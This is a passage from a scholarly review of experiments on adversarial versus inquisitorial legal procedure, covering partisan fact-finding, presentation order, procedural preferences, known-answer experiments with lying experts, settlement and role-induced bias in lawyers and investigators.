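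Half the students worked for a client and expected to earn more if he won. The experimenters told the other half to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible" and said their pay did not depend on the result. Each student also learned which role the other lawyer had. The experimenters controlled what the students found, so that 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts favoured the student's side. Neutral students had no side, so for a pair of them "favourable" meant favourable to one of the two men, chosen arbitrarily.

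The average numbers of facts bought were as follows.

| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Neutral student, neutral opponent | Neutral student, partisan opponent | Partisan student, neutral opponent | Partisan student, partisan opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.0 | 21.5 | 24.5 | 27.5 |
| 50% | 21.6 | 23.6 | 22.4 | 19.6 |
| 75% | 23.5 | 22.5 | 19.5 | 17.0 |

Partisans searched significantly harder than neutral students only when the facts were against them. When the facts were even or favourable, the differences were not significant, and partisans with a strong case bought fewer facts than neutral students did. Lind and colleagues reasoned that a neutral lawyer stops looking once he feels sure what happened, while a partisan stops once he thinks he has enough to win.

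The groups had only eight or ten students each, and the numbers are noisy. Neutral students with neutral opponents bought 19.0 facts in one condition and 23.5 in another, although the conditions differed only in which man the facts favoured. The partisans' average lead when they were losing, about six facts, is not much bigger than this difference of 4.5.

The results also fit poorly with the economic models. Dewatripont and Tirole's neutral investigator searches only if he is paid for results. The neutral students gave up points for every fact, gained nothing from the verdict, and still bought about twenty each. In the model of Beniers and colleagues, an advocate whose opponent has pulled ahead tends to give up, whereas the losing students worked harder. Students in a short experiment may do what the experimenter seems to want. Diamond and Zeisel were sceptical about the losing side's extra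 effort for another reason. The students had one case each, while a public defender has dozens and may respond to a bad start by seeking a plea bargain and spending her time on a case she can win.

The partisans presented almost no evidence that hurt their clients. Lind and colleagues scored each student on a scale from 0, for presenting the same mix of facts he had found, to 1, for presenting only the favourable ones. Partisans averaged between 0.81 and 0.97 and neutral students between 0.01 and 0.15, depending on the condition.

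The partisan students were slightly less one-sided when they expected a partisan opponent. Lind and colleagues suspected that the contest led the students to misread some damaging facts as helpful, since those who overestimated the strength of their case also tended to pass on more facts that hurt it. Diamond and Zeisel thought the students might have disclosed damaging facts that the other side would reveal anyway, as defence lawyers often do with a client's criminal record.

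To see what would reach the judge, Lind and colleagues combined the students' presentations into pairs. Two neutral lawyers represented inquisitorial procedure, and two partisans represented adversarial procedure. A partisan and a neutral lawyer represented a mixed system, which the researchers compared to German criminal courts, where the defence lawyer serves a client but the prosecutor is less of an advocate than in America. In the table, the first number in each split is the share of facts that favour one of the two men. In mixed pairs, that man is the partisan's client. For the pairs with matching roles, the last row is the middle row reversed.

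| Split of the facts found | Split presented by two neutral lawyers | Split presented by a partisan and a neutral lawyer | Split presented by two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |
| 75–25 | 75–25 | 88–12 | 64–36 |

Two partisans reported an even case as even, but made a lopsided case look closer than it was. A rough calculation shows why. The losing partisan bought 27.5 facts, of which a quarter, or about 7, helped his client. The leading partisan bought 17, of which about 13 helped his. If each presents only the helpful facts, the judge hears a split of roughly 35–65. Had both bought the same number, the judge would have heard the true split of 25–75. The leading side's slackness contributed about as much to the shift as the losing side's diligence, although Lind and colleagues stressed only the latter.

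The number of different facts reaching the judge ranged from 18.1 to 20.3 per pair, and the differences were not significant. So two partisans did not bring out more facts between them than two neutral lawyers did, contrary to what Freedman's claim would suggest.

### When the shift toward the weaker side helps

Lind and colleagues saw the shift as a protection against what they called sampling error. An investigation finds only some of the facts, and by bad luck these may be unrepresentative. Suppose the complete evidence about Adams is evenly balanced, but three-quarters of what the investigators find goes against him. Two neutral lawyers will report 25–75, so the judge will get the same unrepresentative picture. Two partisans will report about 36–64, which is nearer the truth. But if the complete evidence is 25–75, the neutral report is exact and the partisans understate the stronger side's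 case. Lind and colleagues conceded this drawback in a footnote.

Which situation is more common depends on how much evidence the investigators have found and on what cases are usually like. Suppose they have found 20 facts, 5 of which favour Adams. If his share of the complete evidence could equally well have been anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the best estimate of it is now about 27 per cent, and a report of 36 per cent is too high. If instead most cases are close, with the true share between 38 and 62 per cent about two-thirds of the time, the best estimate is 36 per cent, which is what the partisans report. This second assumption may be the better one for American trials, since most one-sided cases end in guilty pleas. But with 100 facts, 25 of them for Adams, the best estimate would be about 28 per cent even if most cases were close. The partisans' shift from 25 to 36 per cent is therefore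 a good correction when the case was likely to be close and the investigators found few facts, but it is too large when they found many. The shift comes from the two sides' relative effort, so there is no obvious reason for it to shrink as more facts are found.

The shift also affects which mistakes a court makes. A court might convict only if at least 70 per cent of the facts it hears point to guilt. It would then acquit a guilty defendant with 75 per cent of the facts against him, because only 64 per cent of the facts it heard would point to guilt. An innocent defendant with 25 per cent against him would face 36 per cent in court and still be acquitted. If the court needed only a bare majority, neither verdict would change. Lind and colleagues thought adversarial procedure suited a policy of requiring overwhelming proof.

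A mixed pair helps the partisan's client by roughly ten points, whether that client is ahead or behind. Lind and colleagues suggested this arrangement for a country that wants to give every criminal defendant a constant advantage. It would work only if the defence lawyer had facts of his own to present, and Freedman cites research suggesting that continental defence lawyers often have none.

Nobody gave a verdict in this experiment, so we do not know how a judge would have interpreted a 36–64 split. A judge who knew that both lawyers were partisans, and knew how partisans behave when they are ahead or behind, could in principle work back to 25–75, but this would be difficult for a juror.

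### Who speaks last

When each side presents its own case, one has to go first. In 1972 Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli tested whether the order matters. They varied whether the prosecution or the defence went first, and whether each side built up from its weak points to its strong ones or the reverse. In three of the four conditions they found a recency effect, meaning that the judges gave most weight to what they heard last. The student judges in the 1972 bias experiment also favoured the side that presented last.

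Any effect of speaking order is pure error, since the order has nothing to do with guilt. It could matter in practice because legal systems order the speakers differently. In American federal courts the prosecution speaks first and last in closing argument, while German law gives the defendant the last word.

Later results conflict. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, argued that the earlier experiments had not imitated courtroom practice closely enough. He kept the structure of a criminal trial, varied the order of the witnesses and their testimony, and found primacy effects. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, review studies that found primacy effects and others that found recency effects. The result seems to depend partly on how the experimenter asks for judgments. In one study they describe, people who estimated the probability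 of guilt after every new item showed a recency effect, while people who gave a single estimate at the end showed a recency effect only if they had received background information.

Engel and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 221 and 332 participants, about an employee accused of stealing from his company's safe. Participants saw each piece of evidence once. Halfway through, the experimenters asked some of them which way they were leaning. In both experiments the later evidence counted for more, and stating a leaning did not change this. If people clung to early theories as tightly as Fuller believed, those who had stated a leaning should have given more weight to the early evidence. But the participants were not conducting an inquiry, and they had little invested in their first impression.

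Engel and colleagues concluded that the defendant should speak last if the aim is to prevent false convictions. In the version of the case they used, the evidence made the defendant's guilt more than 99.9 per cent probable. A rule that favoured the defendant would therefore have made their participants less accurate, and the argument for it depends on false convictions being worse than false acquittals.

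### Which procedure people prefer

Thibaut and Walker also asked people which procedure they thought fair. In one experiment, as Diamond and Zeisel describe it, participants were accused of business espionage. Some had reason to think they were guilty, some had reason to think they were innocent, and some did not know. Each went through an adversarial or an inquisitorial trial and received a verdict. Both the accused and the people watching rated the adversarial trial more highly.

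The next study tested separately the three ways in which the adversarial trial differed from the inquisitorial one. The adversarial trial had two lawyers instead of one, gave the client a lawyer on their side, and let the client choose that lawyer. Each feature added about equally to participants' satisfaction. Observers cared only that there were two lawyers. In another experiment, the procedure seemed equally just whether the judge was very active or very passive. If that holds outside the laboratory, a country could let its judges question witnesses much more than American judges do without making trials seem less fair.

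College students in the United States, England, France and Germany preferred the adversarial method to three alternatives that gave officials more control. Thibaut and Walker also borrowed an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own position. Students who did not yet know which side of a dispute they would be on still preferred adversarial procedure.

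The pattern isn't universal. Sevier (2020), in *A \[Relational\] Theory of Procedure* cites a 2003 study in which Americans preferred the adversarial system and Dutch participants preferred the inquisitorial one, and each group rated its preferred system as fairer. He also cites researchers who found that people thought inquisitorial procedure was as fair as adversarial procedure if they believed officials carried it out reasonably.

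None of this is evidence about accuracy. People may like a procedure because it lets them tell their own story, and a guilty defendant has reason to prefer an inaccurate one.

### Disputes about truth and disputes about interests

Thibaut and Walker drew their work together in *A Theory of Procedure* (1978). They wrote it during a debate over proposals for a "science court", a panel that would settle factual questions behind public policy, such as the risks of a technology, away from political pressure. They argued that the right procedure depends on the kind of conflict between the parties.

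Thibaut and Walker distinguished two kinds of conflict. In a *cognitive conflict*, the aim is truth, and everyone involved gains from getting the right answer, as when two engineers disagree about why a bridge cracked. In a *conflict of interest*, such as two brothers dividing an estate, the aim is a just distribution. Whatever one side gains the other loses, so the two will not agree that any one solution is correct.

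They then classified procedures by who holds two kinds of control. Decision control is the power to determine the outcome, and process control is the power to choose and develop the information on which the decision rests. In *Efficient Procedure*, Lea and Walker (1979) arrange procedures on a line. Bargaining, in which the disputants keep full control of both the process and the decision, is at one end. Mediation and arbitration come next, with the American trial close to arbitration. A wholly autocratic procedure, in which an outsider has complete control, is at the other end, and the ideal inquisitorial trial is very close to it.

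For a cognitive conflict, Thibaut and Walker recommended giving both kinds of control to a disinterested decision-maker, because one person following one plan of inquiry is more likely to find the relevant information and has less to keep track of. For a conflict of interest, they recommended giving decision control to a third party and most of the process control to the disputants, because each side knows its own circumstances and can present them in full. This may slant the evidence, but the parties are more likely to feel they have had a fair hearing. For the few disputes that are both kinds at once, they proposed two stages, first settling the facts and then dividing the gains and losses.

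Thibaut and Walker classed all lawsuits and criminal trials as conflicts of interest, and so recommended adversarial procedure for them. This is a weaker endorsement than it sounds, because they recommended control by a neutral official where truth was the goal. Their experiments had seemed to support adversarial procedure as a guard against error, but they were now defending it mainly as a matter of justice.

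The theory's weak point is that it sorts disputes by what the parties want rather than by what the court needs to know. Whether Zemp threw something at Adams does not depend on Adams wanting to be acquitted. Thibaut and Walker ranked truth second in court because they thought nobody relies on the facts once the court has divided the outcomes, whereas scientists build on each other's findings. That may be true of many contract disputes, but it is hard to accept for a murder, where a wrong verdict can leave the killer free.

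Sevier made a similar objection. He argued that a court deciding who committed a murder faces the same sort of question as a scientist, but that in other trials the court mostly has to judge conduct against a standard. In a Michigan case from the 1950s, a woman had stopped at a blinking red light on a misty night, started across the intersection and collided with another car. How fast the cars were going was a question of fact. Whether the other car was close enough to make crossing unreasonable was, one of the judges wrote, a matter of human judgment. Sevier proposed ranking disputes by how far they depend on comparing a person's conduct with other people's, which he called their relationality.

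He tested these ideas on the public in three experiments. In the first, people saw "whodunit" murder cases as far more about truth than justice, and cases that depended on comparisons as far more about justice than truth. They also saw deciding liability as mainly about truth and deciding punishment as mainly about justice. In the second, they thought inquisitorial procedures gave priority to factual accuracy and adversarial procedures to fairness of process. The third suggested that people are more willing to accept a court and its decision when the procedure matches the dispute, for example when an inquisitorial court decides a case that depends on the facts.

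The public seems to share Thibaut and Walker's view of the two procedures but not their view of trials. If people's impressions decided the matter, a trial over who committed a murder would go to an inquisitorial court. But Sevier measured only people's beliefs about accuracy. People may be right that an official inquiry finds more of the truth, or they may only be assuming that a neutral person must be more accurate than two partisans.

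### From the laboratory to the courts

Diamond and Zeisel thought the comparison with real courts was strained throughout. They called the inquisitorial procedure in some experiments a parody, for example where the judge got information only by questioning the parties and stopped once he thought he had enough. Comparing two extremes also cannot show whether the best arrangement lies somewhere between them. They doubted that students could stand in for the public on questions of fairness, since educated people may be less willing to hand power to an official. The book's first studies examined when people want a third party to decide their dispute, but the rules forbade compromise, which is how most lawsuits end.

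Lind and Walker replied to such critics in 1979 that the experiments were meant to test a theory, so they had to include the theory's variables but did not have to reproduce a courtroom. If the theory held only for some kinds of dispute, they said, further tests would reveal it. Anderson and Hayden (1980), in *Questions of Validity and Drawing Conclusions from Simulation Studies in Procedural Justice*, found this inconsistent, because the same researchers used their results to recommend changes to real procedures. For example, Thibaut and Walker had offered their findings as support for adversarial hearings on disability benefits, teacher dismissals and student suspensions. Anderson and Hayden also pointed out that further tests will not reveal a limit on the theory if it applies only to types of case that nobody tests.

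They had some evidence that the choice of subjects matters too. Pauline Houlden, who had worked on several of the Carolina experiments, asked both psychology students and prisoners in a Florida county jail about plea bargaining, and the two groups answered a number of the questions differently.

The point about untested cases applies especially to the experiments on bias, order and investigation, because Lind and colleagues used very similar cases in all three. The question in each case was whether a man who had clearly hurt someone was justified in doing so. No witness lied, misremembered or picked out the wrong man, and there was no way to show that a student judge had reached the wrong verdict. Later experimenters dealt with this last problem by showing witnesses an event whose details the experimenters already knew.

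## Experiments that score decisions against a known answer

An experimenter who fixes the facts in advance can tell whether a verdict is correct, which nobody could do in the 1972 experiment on biased judges. If a film shows that the man in the red shirt threw the first punch, a witness who names the other man is mistaken, and so is a judge who believes her. The experimenter could then tell whether a drop in convictions like the one in 1972 was a correction or an error.

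Experimenters have created cases with a known answer in two ways. Psychologists showed people an event. Economists gave some participants information, paid everyone according to the outcome, and observed whether the information reached the person deciding. Both methods are limited to questions with a definite answer, roughly those about what Damaska called external facts, so neither can score a finding that a driver behaved unreasonably.

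### What a partisan interview does to a witness

Damaska had warned that preparing with a partisan can change what a witness remembers. Sheppard and Vidmar (1980), in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, tested this in two studies, with 52 and 51 witnesses. Psychology undergraduates watched a film of a fight. A fellow student playing a lawyer then interviewed each of them, either on behalf of a client or as a neutral. Every witness had a different lawyer. A week after the film, the witnesses testified at a simulated trial.

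In both studies, witnesses interviewed by partisan lawyers slanted their testimony towards the lawyer's client. They had all watched the same fight, so the interviews probably caused the slant.

The effect depended heavily on the lawyer's Machiavellianism, or readiness to manipulate other people, which appeared in the interviews as aggressiveness. Partisan lawyers who scored low on this trait often elicited testimony that hurt their clients. They may simply have let the witness say what she had seen, since an honest account of a fight will often hurt one side.

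The slant also affected adjudicators who knew nothing of the interviews. Their impressions of the facts, and of who was responsible, differed depending on the testimony they heard. Diamond and Zeisel had suggested that judges discount what a known partisan tells them. In this experiment the partisan's influence came through a witness who had no obvious stake and may well have believed what she was saying, so the adjudicators had little reason to discount her testimony.

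This is a problem for the more optimistic economic models. The judge in Emons and Fluet's model can correct for exaggeration because she knows how far a party in that position will exaggerate. To do the same, a real judge would have to know how hard the lawyer had pushed in a private conversation weeks earlier.

Sheppard and Vidmar thought their results probably understated the effect, because trained lawyers should be more persuasive than students. They also accepted that real procedures may have safeguards that a simulation lacks. One might be a statement that police take before any lawyer speaks to the witness, but police interviews carry their own risk because a detective usually has a suspect in mind. The neutral interviewers in the experiment did not. The experiment therefore compares a partisan with an ideal neutral, and provides little evidence about officials who have already formed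 the sort of early theory Fuller worried about.

### Whether the honest side knows what to ask

Unlike Sheppard and Vidmar's witnesses, the parties that Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) studied in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* had a reason to hide information. In their experiments, which ran over several years, two parties disputed a sum of money before a referee. "Mr. Right" deserved to win, while "Mr. Wrong" knew a hidden fact that would discredit his own case.

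In the adversarial version, the two parties had complete control over developing and presenting the facts, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the whole inquiry and made the decision, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result. The experimenters scored each procedure on *revelation*, meaning whether the hidden fact came out, and on the accuracy of the decision.

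Which procedure did better depended on what Mr. Right knew at the start. When only Mr. Wrong knew anything about the discrediting fact (*private* information), the inquisitorial procedure revealed more information and led to more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue about what Mr. Wrong was hiding (*correlated* information), the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

Suppose a dealer sells a car that he knows spent a week under flood water. If the buyer knows only that the engine died, he has to guess what to ask, and a passive judge can't help him. An official knows just as little, but he can question the dealer about the car's whole history, and the dealer can't steer the hearing away from a subject. If the buyer has noticed a waterline under the carpet, he knows which question to press and has a financial stake in the answer. The official may not learn of the waterline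 unless he asks the buyer about it. This is only a plausible account of the reversal, but it agrees with Milgrom and Roberts, in whose model an unsophisticated judge learns everything from two opposed parties when both hold all the documents.

If this is right, part of the dispute between the two procedures is about disclosure. A rule that makes each side show the other its documents before trial makes private information more like correlated information, and so improves the conditions for adversarial procedure. The worrying case is an adversarial trial with weak disclosure, such as one in which the police have a witness statement that would clear the defendant and the defence does not know it exists.

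Referees often had to decide without learning the hidden fact. Shin's model predicts that an adversarial referee should do better in these cases, because he can draw an inference from the silence of the party more likely to have evidence. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) reports that referees did not reason this way. In the published version, *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (Block and Parker, 2004), inquisitorial referees were more accurate when no decisive fact had emerged.

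Adversarial referees were also more inclined to split the money equally. This fits Dewatripont and Tirole's account, in which a contest between advocates tends to end in a middle verdict. If $20 belongs entirely to one party, an equal split is always $10 off. Awarding it all by coin toss is $20 off half the time, so the average error is also $10. The referees who split the money avoided the largest error but did no better than chance on average, as one would expect if they inferred nothing from the silence.

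Other experiments have found the same weakness outside the courtroom. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested whether people treat an undisclosed fact as a bad sign, as the step-by-step reasoning about the plaintiff's missing document requires. They were not sceptical enough, and the people holding the information took advantage by withholding some of it. When the experimenters told participants after every round what the other side had withheld, behaviour slowly moved towards full disclosure. Jurors, however, usually decide one case and never find out whether they were right. Professional judges decide many more, but they seldom learn the truth either.

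### Competing experts who know the answer

In Boudreau and McCubbins's *Nothing But the Truth?* (2008), the advocates knew the right answers and were free to lie. The 324 participants, all students at a large public university, answered two-option math problems from the SAT, the American college entrance test. They had sixty seconds per problem, and gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank. A control group worked alone.

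In the other groups, the experimenters picked two participants as experts before each problem, showed them the correct answer and had each recommend "a" or "b" to the rest, usually eleven people, whom Boudreau and McCubbins call jurors. One expert earned 50 cents for every juror who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every juror who answered wrongly. The other expert's payments were the reverse. The jurors knew that one expert gained when they were right and the other when they were wrong, but not which was which.

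In theory, jurors who cannot solve a problem themselves should learn nothing from two opposing experts. If one expert recommends "a" and the other "b", a juror knows no more than she did before. Agreement would be more useful to her, because the friendly expert has no reason to mislead, but an opponent who understood this would never agree.

The results are less favourable to competition than the paper's abstract, which states that competition alone let jurors improve their decisions. Two competing experts raised the chance of a right answer by 14 percentage points over the control group, but the confidence interval runs from just below zero to 28, and earnings did not rise significantly. The clear gain came when both experts told the truth, which raised the chance of a right answer by 37 points. Jurors seem to have assumed that matching statements were true, and they were nearly always right,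 since both experts lied on only two occasions. Competition therefore helped mostly when the experts agreed, and a lawyer with a client to protect is unlikely to agree so readily with the other side.

Vespa and Wilson, in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, tested a richer setting where a listener can in theory learn everything by comparing the claims of several speakers with a stake in the decision. Their listeners usually learned only part of it. The speakers exaggerated, and the listeners used various rules of thumb to interpret what they said.

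Boudreau and McCubbins then added rules that resemble those of a court. The first was a fine for lying, meant to represent a perjury charge or a ruined reputation. A $15 fine makes honesty the better choice whatever happens. An opponent who lies and fools all eleven jurors earns $5.50 but loses $9.50 overall after the fine, while one who tells the truth loses $5.50 at worst. The $15 fine made experts 44 percentage points more likely to tell the truth than competition alone did. A $1 fine had nearly as large an effect, 41 points, which is odd because the opponent gains a dollar for each juror moved from the right answer to the wrong one, so a lie is profitable once it fools two jurors. Perhaps the fine worked partly by marking lying as forbidden, or perhaps students playing for small sums did not work out the odds.

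The second rule was a check, meant to represent cross-examination. The experimenters replaced any false statement with the correct answer before passing it on, either every time or with a 50 per cent chance. A check alone did not make the experts significantly more truthful, but adding a fine for those caught did. This check was much more reliable than real cross-examination because the experimenters knew the correct answers. A cross-examiner can only raise doubts and, in Fluet and Lanzi's model, may raise them about an honest witness.

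In a third arrangement, each expert could make up to three arguments, choosing from a list of good and bad ones or writing their own, and the jurors read a transcript. In some sessions each argument cost the expert $1. The friendly expert always told the truth and the opponent always lied, so every juror saw the experts contradict each other. Even so, jurors were 43 to 44 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than people working alone. Here the improvement cannot have come from more honest experts, so it must have come from the arguments.

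*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) reports who benefited in the same experiments. It divides participants at the median SAT mathematics score and counts a problem as hard if fewer than half of the control group solved it. The table gives estimated average earnings per problem, in cents.

| Condition | Lower-scoring jurors | Higher-scoring jurors | Easy problems | Hard problems |
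|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Competing experts only | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| $15 fine for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Every statement checked, no fine | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Half checked, no fine | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| Half checked, $1 fine if caught | 20 | 16 | 35 | 43 |
| Half checked, $2 fine if caught | 29 | 39 | 45 | 14 |
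| Free exchange of reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Exchange of reasons at $1 each | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |

Competition alone did not help the lower-scoring jurors, who earned 7 cents with experts and 9 without. A juror can tell which expert is lying only if she can nearly solve the problem herself. Competition did raise earnings on hard problems from 2 cents to 13, which means the excess of right answers over wrong ones rose from 4 to 26 per 100 problems. But earnings on hard problems remained significantly below those on easy ones, and far below the 34 to 40 cents that jurors earned on hard problems when experts were fined for every lie.

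Exchanging reasons raised earnings on easy problems, where jurors needed the least help, from 25 cents to between 41 and 45 cents. On hard problems, earnings stayed at 12 cents, no higher than with bare statements. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that most jurors could not follow the arguments about hard problems, or that the experts simply accused each other of lying.

Boudreau and McCubbins also conclude, on thin evidence, that reasons closed the gap between the two groups of jurors. When reasons cost $1, higher-scoring jurors earned 11 cents more than lower-scoring ones, compared with 12 cents more under competition alone. They count the gap as closed because the 11-cent difference was not statistically significant. Both groups gained a lot, but the gap may have remained.

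Some other entries in the table are hard to believe. When half the statements were checked, earnings on hard problems were −9 cents with no fine, 43 cents with a $1 fine and 14 cents with a $2 fine. It is unclear why doubling the fine would reduce earnings so much, though each condition used a different selection of problems, which may explain some of the drop. A few estimates also exceed 50 cents, the most anyone could earn, because they come from a statistical model. The finding that fines and full checks help deserves more trust than any single figure because several conditions support it.

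Jurors also made mistakes when they knew that every statement was true. Some said afterwards that they had been bored, had slipped up, or had wanted to see what would happen. Boudreau and McCubbins cite an earlier experiment that paid people to predict heads on a coin toss, however the coin landed. Participants predicted heads only 86 per cent of the time. A score in the eighties may therefore be close to the best that any procedure can achieve in a laboratory.

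### What the parties spend and when they settle

Procedure also affects how many disputes reach a judge and how much the parties spend on them. Economists tested this with 234 students in Lausanne, who played doctors and patients for forty rounds. A doctor could pay between 20 and 90 tokens to be careful, which cut the chance of harming the patient from 50 to 10 per cent. Harm cost the patient 100 tokens, and the patient sued for that amount. In half of the rounds, the two could settle first. At trial, each side chose how much to spend, and the side with the better case had a head start added to its spending. The side with the higher total won. The head start was 20 tokens in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial version, because an inquisitorial judge's own inquiries carry more weight.

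When the two litigants went straight to trial, they spent an average of 53 tokens each under the adversarial version and 41 under the inquisitorial one. The experimenters' model had predicted 40 and 15, so an active judge saved only about half as much as expected. Litigants spent more when settlement talks had failed, at 75 and 51 tokens, perhaps because the talks had made them angry or because only the stubborn ones went on to trial.

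The adversarial trial was more expensive, which gave the parties more reason to settle. They settled 51 per cent of cases in the adversarial version and 43.5 per cent in the inquisitorial one, though the difference was no longer statistically significant once the experimenters added controls. Careful doctors also settled on worse terms in the adversarial version, where the judge was less likely to recognise a good case. They paid an average of 58 tokens, compared with 38 in the inquisitorial version.

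When no settlement was possible, doctors were careful 56 per cent of the time in the inquisitorial version and 45 per cent in the adversarial one. When settlement was possible, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant, and after allowing for the cost of care the experimenters could not confirm an effect.

These results do not measure accuracy. Careful doctors won more often in the inquisitorial version only because the experimenters had given them a larger initial advantage. The design assumes that the judge's inquiries favour the side that deserves to win, which Fuller doubted. Whether the parties are evenly matched may matter as much as the judge's role. In the model in *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems* (Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler, 2025), adversarial procedure produces better settlements between equal parties. Inquisitorial procedure does better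 once one party has more than a moderate advantage in costs or resources, because the judge can limit the bias in what the stronger party presents.

### What the designs leave out

In the economic experiments, at least one participant always knew the decisive fact. Mr. Wrong knew what discredited him, and both of Boudreau and McCubbins's experts had seen the answer. These experiments therefore test how well a procedure extracts knowledge from people who have it, but not how well it finds new information, which was the point of Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for advocates. In many real cases, nobody in court knows what happened, as when an honest witness has identified the wrong man and the police have stopped looking for anyone else.

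The scoring also treats all errors alike. A juror lost 50 cents for choosing "a" when the answer was "b", or "b" when it was "a". The maths problems have no equivalent of a presumption of innocence or of a rule that one side must lose when the evidence is unclear. Jurors also answered alone, without discussing the problems as a jury would.

The choice of participants also matters. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges as subjects can plausibly show how judges decide. Most of the experimental evidence they review shows lay people behaving very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks. This is less of a problem for the adversarial half of the comparison, since real jurors are lay people too, than for the inquisitorial half, where an amateur referee stood in for an official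 who may have questioned thousands of witnesses. Such an official might be better at spotting what a party is hiding, or quicker to settle on a familiar story, and Block and colleagues' results cannot show which.

Finally, the opponent in the maths experiments lied deliberately. They had seen the correct answer, recommended the wrong one for money, and presumably never came to believe it. Lawyers and expert witnesses rarely get to see the correct answer, and they may work for one side for months before they speak in court.

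## How taking a side changes the beliefs of lawyers, investigators and experts

Before trial, a prosecutor has to decide whether the evidence justifies a charge, and a defence lawyer has to advise her client on whether to accept a plea offer. Both need a realistic estimate of who would win. In the adversarial ideal, advocates know how strong their case is and merely argue one side of it. Researchers have tested this assumption by looking for role-induced bias, a shift in a person's own beliefs toward the side that person has to represent.

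Real lawyers' predictions tend to favor their clients, but a lawyer may have taken a case because she already believed in it. Experimenters therefore assign sides at random. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, explains that if two random groups systematically predict different results for the same case, at least one group must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. The comparison does not show which group is wrong. Only one may be biased, or both may be biased in the same direction, one more than the other.

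### Forty minutes in a role

Spamann ran his experiment as an exercise in a company law course at two leading American law schools. The 391 students staged a Supreme Court argument about insider trading in groups of three. In each group, one student represented the government, one represented a fund manager who had traded on leaked information, and one played a justice. Afterwards Spamann asked them in an anonymous survey who would win.

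Half of the students who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20 per cent of those who had represented the fund manager and 40 per cent of those who had played justices. In five of the six semesters, the students had learned their roles in class and spent 40 minutes or less on the case. In the other semester they had known their roles for five days, and the gap was about the same. Spamann also cites an earlier study of moot court competitions, which found a similar bias in students who had typically worked for more than 30 hours. The bias seems to arise almost at once and then grow little, if at all. Spamann notes that a gap of 30 points could arise even if 70 per cent of the students had no bias.

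People who investigate facts show the same bias. Dan Simon, a law professor at the University of Southern California, and two colleagues asked 300 people of varied ages and backgrounds to investigate whether a student had cheated. Some investigated for the prosecution, some for the defence, and some for the judge and both parties. The experiment, which O'Sullivan (2008) describes in *The Legal System's Structure and Objectivity*, was meant to compare American police, who in effect work for one side, with continental investigators. Simon's team told participants to be fair, and all saw evidence on both sides. Those working for the prosecution were considerably more likely to think the student guilty than those working for the defence, and the neutral group's answers fell in between. But the neutral group, like Sheppard and Vidmar's neutral interviewers, had no early suspicion to defend.

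The partisan investigators also distrusted the person investigating for the other side, and expected to be distrusted in return. In *The Adversarial Mindset*, Simon, Ahn and colleagues (2020) call this "otherside bias". People in a contest view their own position favourably and assume that their opponents are distorting things in the opposite direction.

### Playing down the other side's evidence

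Participants in experiments that assign them a side might only be saying what they think the role requires. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, tried to rule this out by ending the role before asking for a judgment. Students in Bonn imagined that they were interns for the prosecution or the defence in the case of an employee accused of robbing his company's safe. They read the evidence and spent twenty minutes sketching a pleading, then had to predict how real judges had decided. Engel and Glöckner had shown the case to four judges in Oldenburg, three of whom would have convicted.

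| Experiment | Students | Reason to be accurate | Prosecution side predicting conviction | Defence side predicting conviction | Prosecution side's average probability of guilt | Defence side's average probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | €5 for a correct prediction | 64% | 50% | 66% | 50% |
| 2 | 92 | One-in-ten chance of €100 for a correct prediction | 56% | 40% | 65% | 55% |
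| 3 | 29 | A better plea bargain for their side | 46% | 37% | 65% | 49% |

The gap in predicted verdicts was 14 points in the first experiment and 16 in the second, close to the 17 points that Engel and Glöckner report for Simon's investigators. Neither result is strong alone. The first passed a one-sided significance test, but the second passed only when Engel and Glöckner left out seven students whose own verdict differed from their prediction, and narrowly failed otherwise. A correct answer was worth only €10 on average, because one student in ten collected the €100 prize, which Engel and Glöckner describe as a high incentive.

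Before the trial exercise, the students had also rated facts like those in the case, set in unrelated stories. For example, they rated how far they trusted a bystander who was 95 per cent sure that he had recognised someone carrying flowers. After the exercise they rated the same kinds of facts again, on a scale from −500 to 500. The prosecution side marked down the evidence in the employee's favour by an average of 125 points, and the defence side marked down the evidence against him by 55. Each side's ratings of its own evidence hardly changed. The two sides had looked up the incriminating and exculpatory items about equally often, so the difference came from how they weighed the evidence.

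Engel and Glöckner conclude that people settle on a coherent story and then revalue the facts to fit it. Statistically, this revaluation accounts for the whole effect of the role. But the students rated the evidence the second time only after predicting the verdict, so some may have been justifying their prediction. Students who took longer to predict showed little bias. Either thinking longer helped them, or less biased people found the question harder.

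Professional training does not seem to remove the bias. David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger ran ten experiments with 3,104 Americans. Two samples were professional lawyers and eight were recruited on an online marketplace for small jobs (Melnikoff 2020, *Reporting Summary*). Offering people money to advocate for someone was enough to change their beliefs about character, guilt and punishment. The bias also appeared in the lawyers, and in people who were paid to hold true beliefs. Melnikoff and Strohminger concluded that it is automatic and that advocates cannot control it. They planned samples large enough to detect small effects, so the bias could be reliable without being large.

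### Experts and the side that hires them

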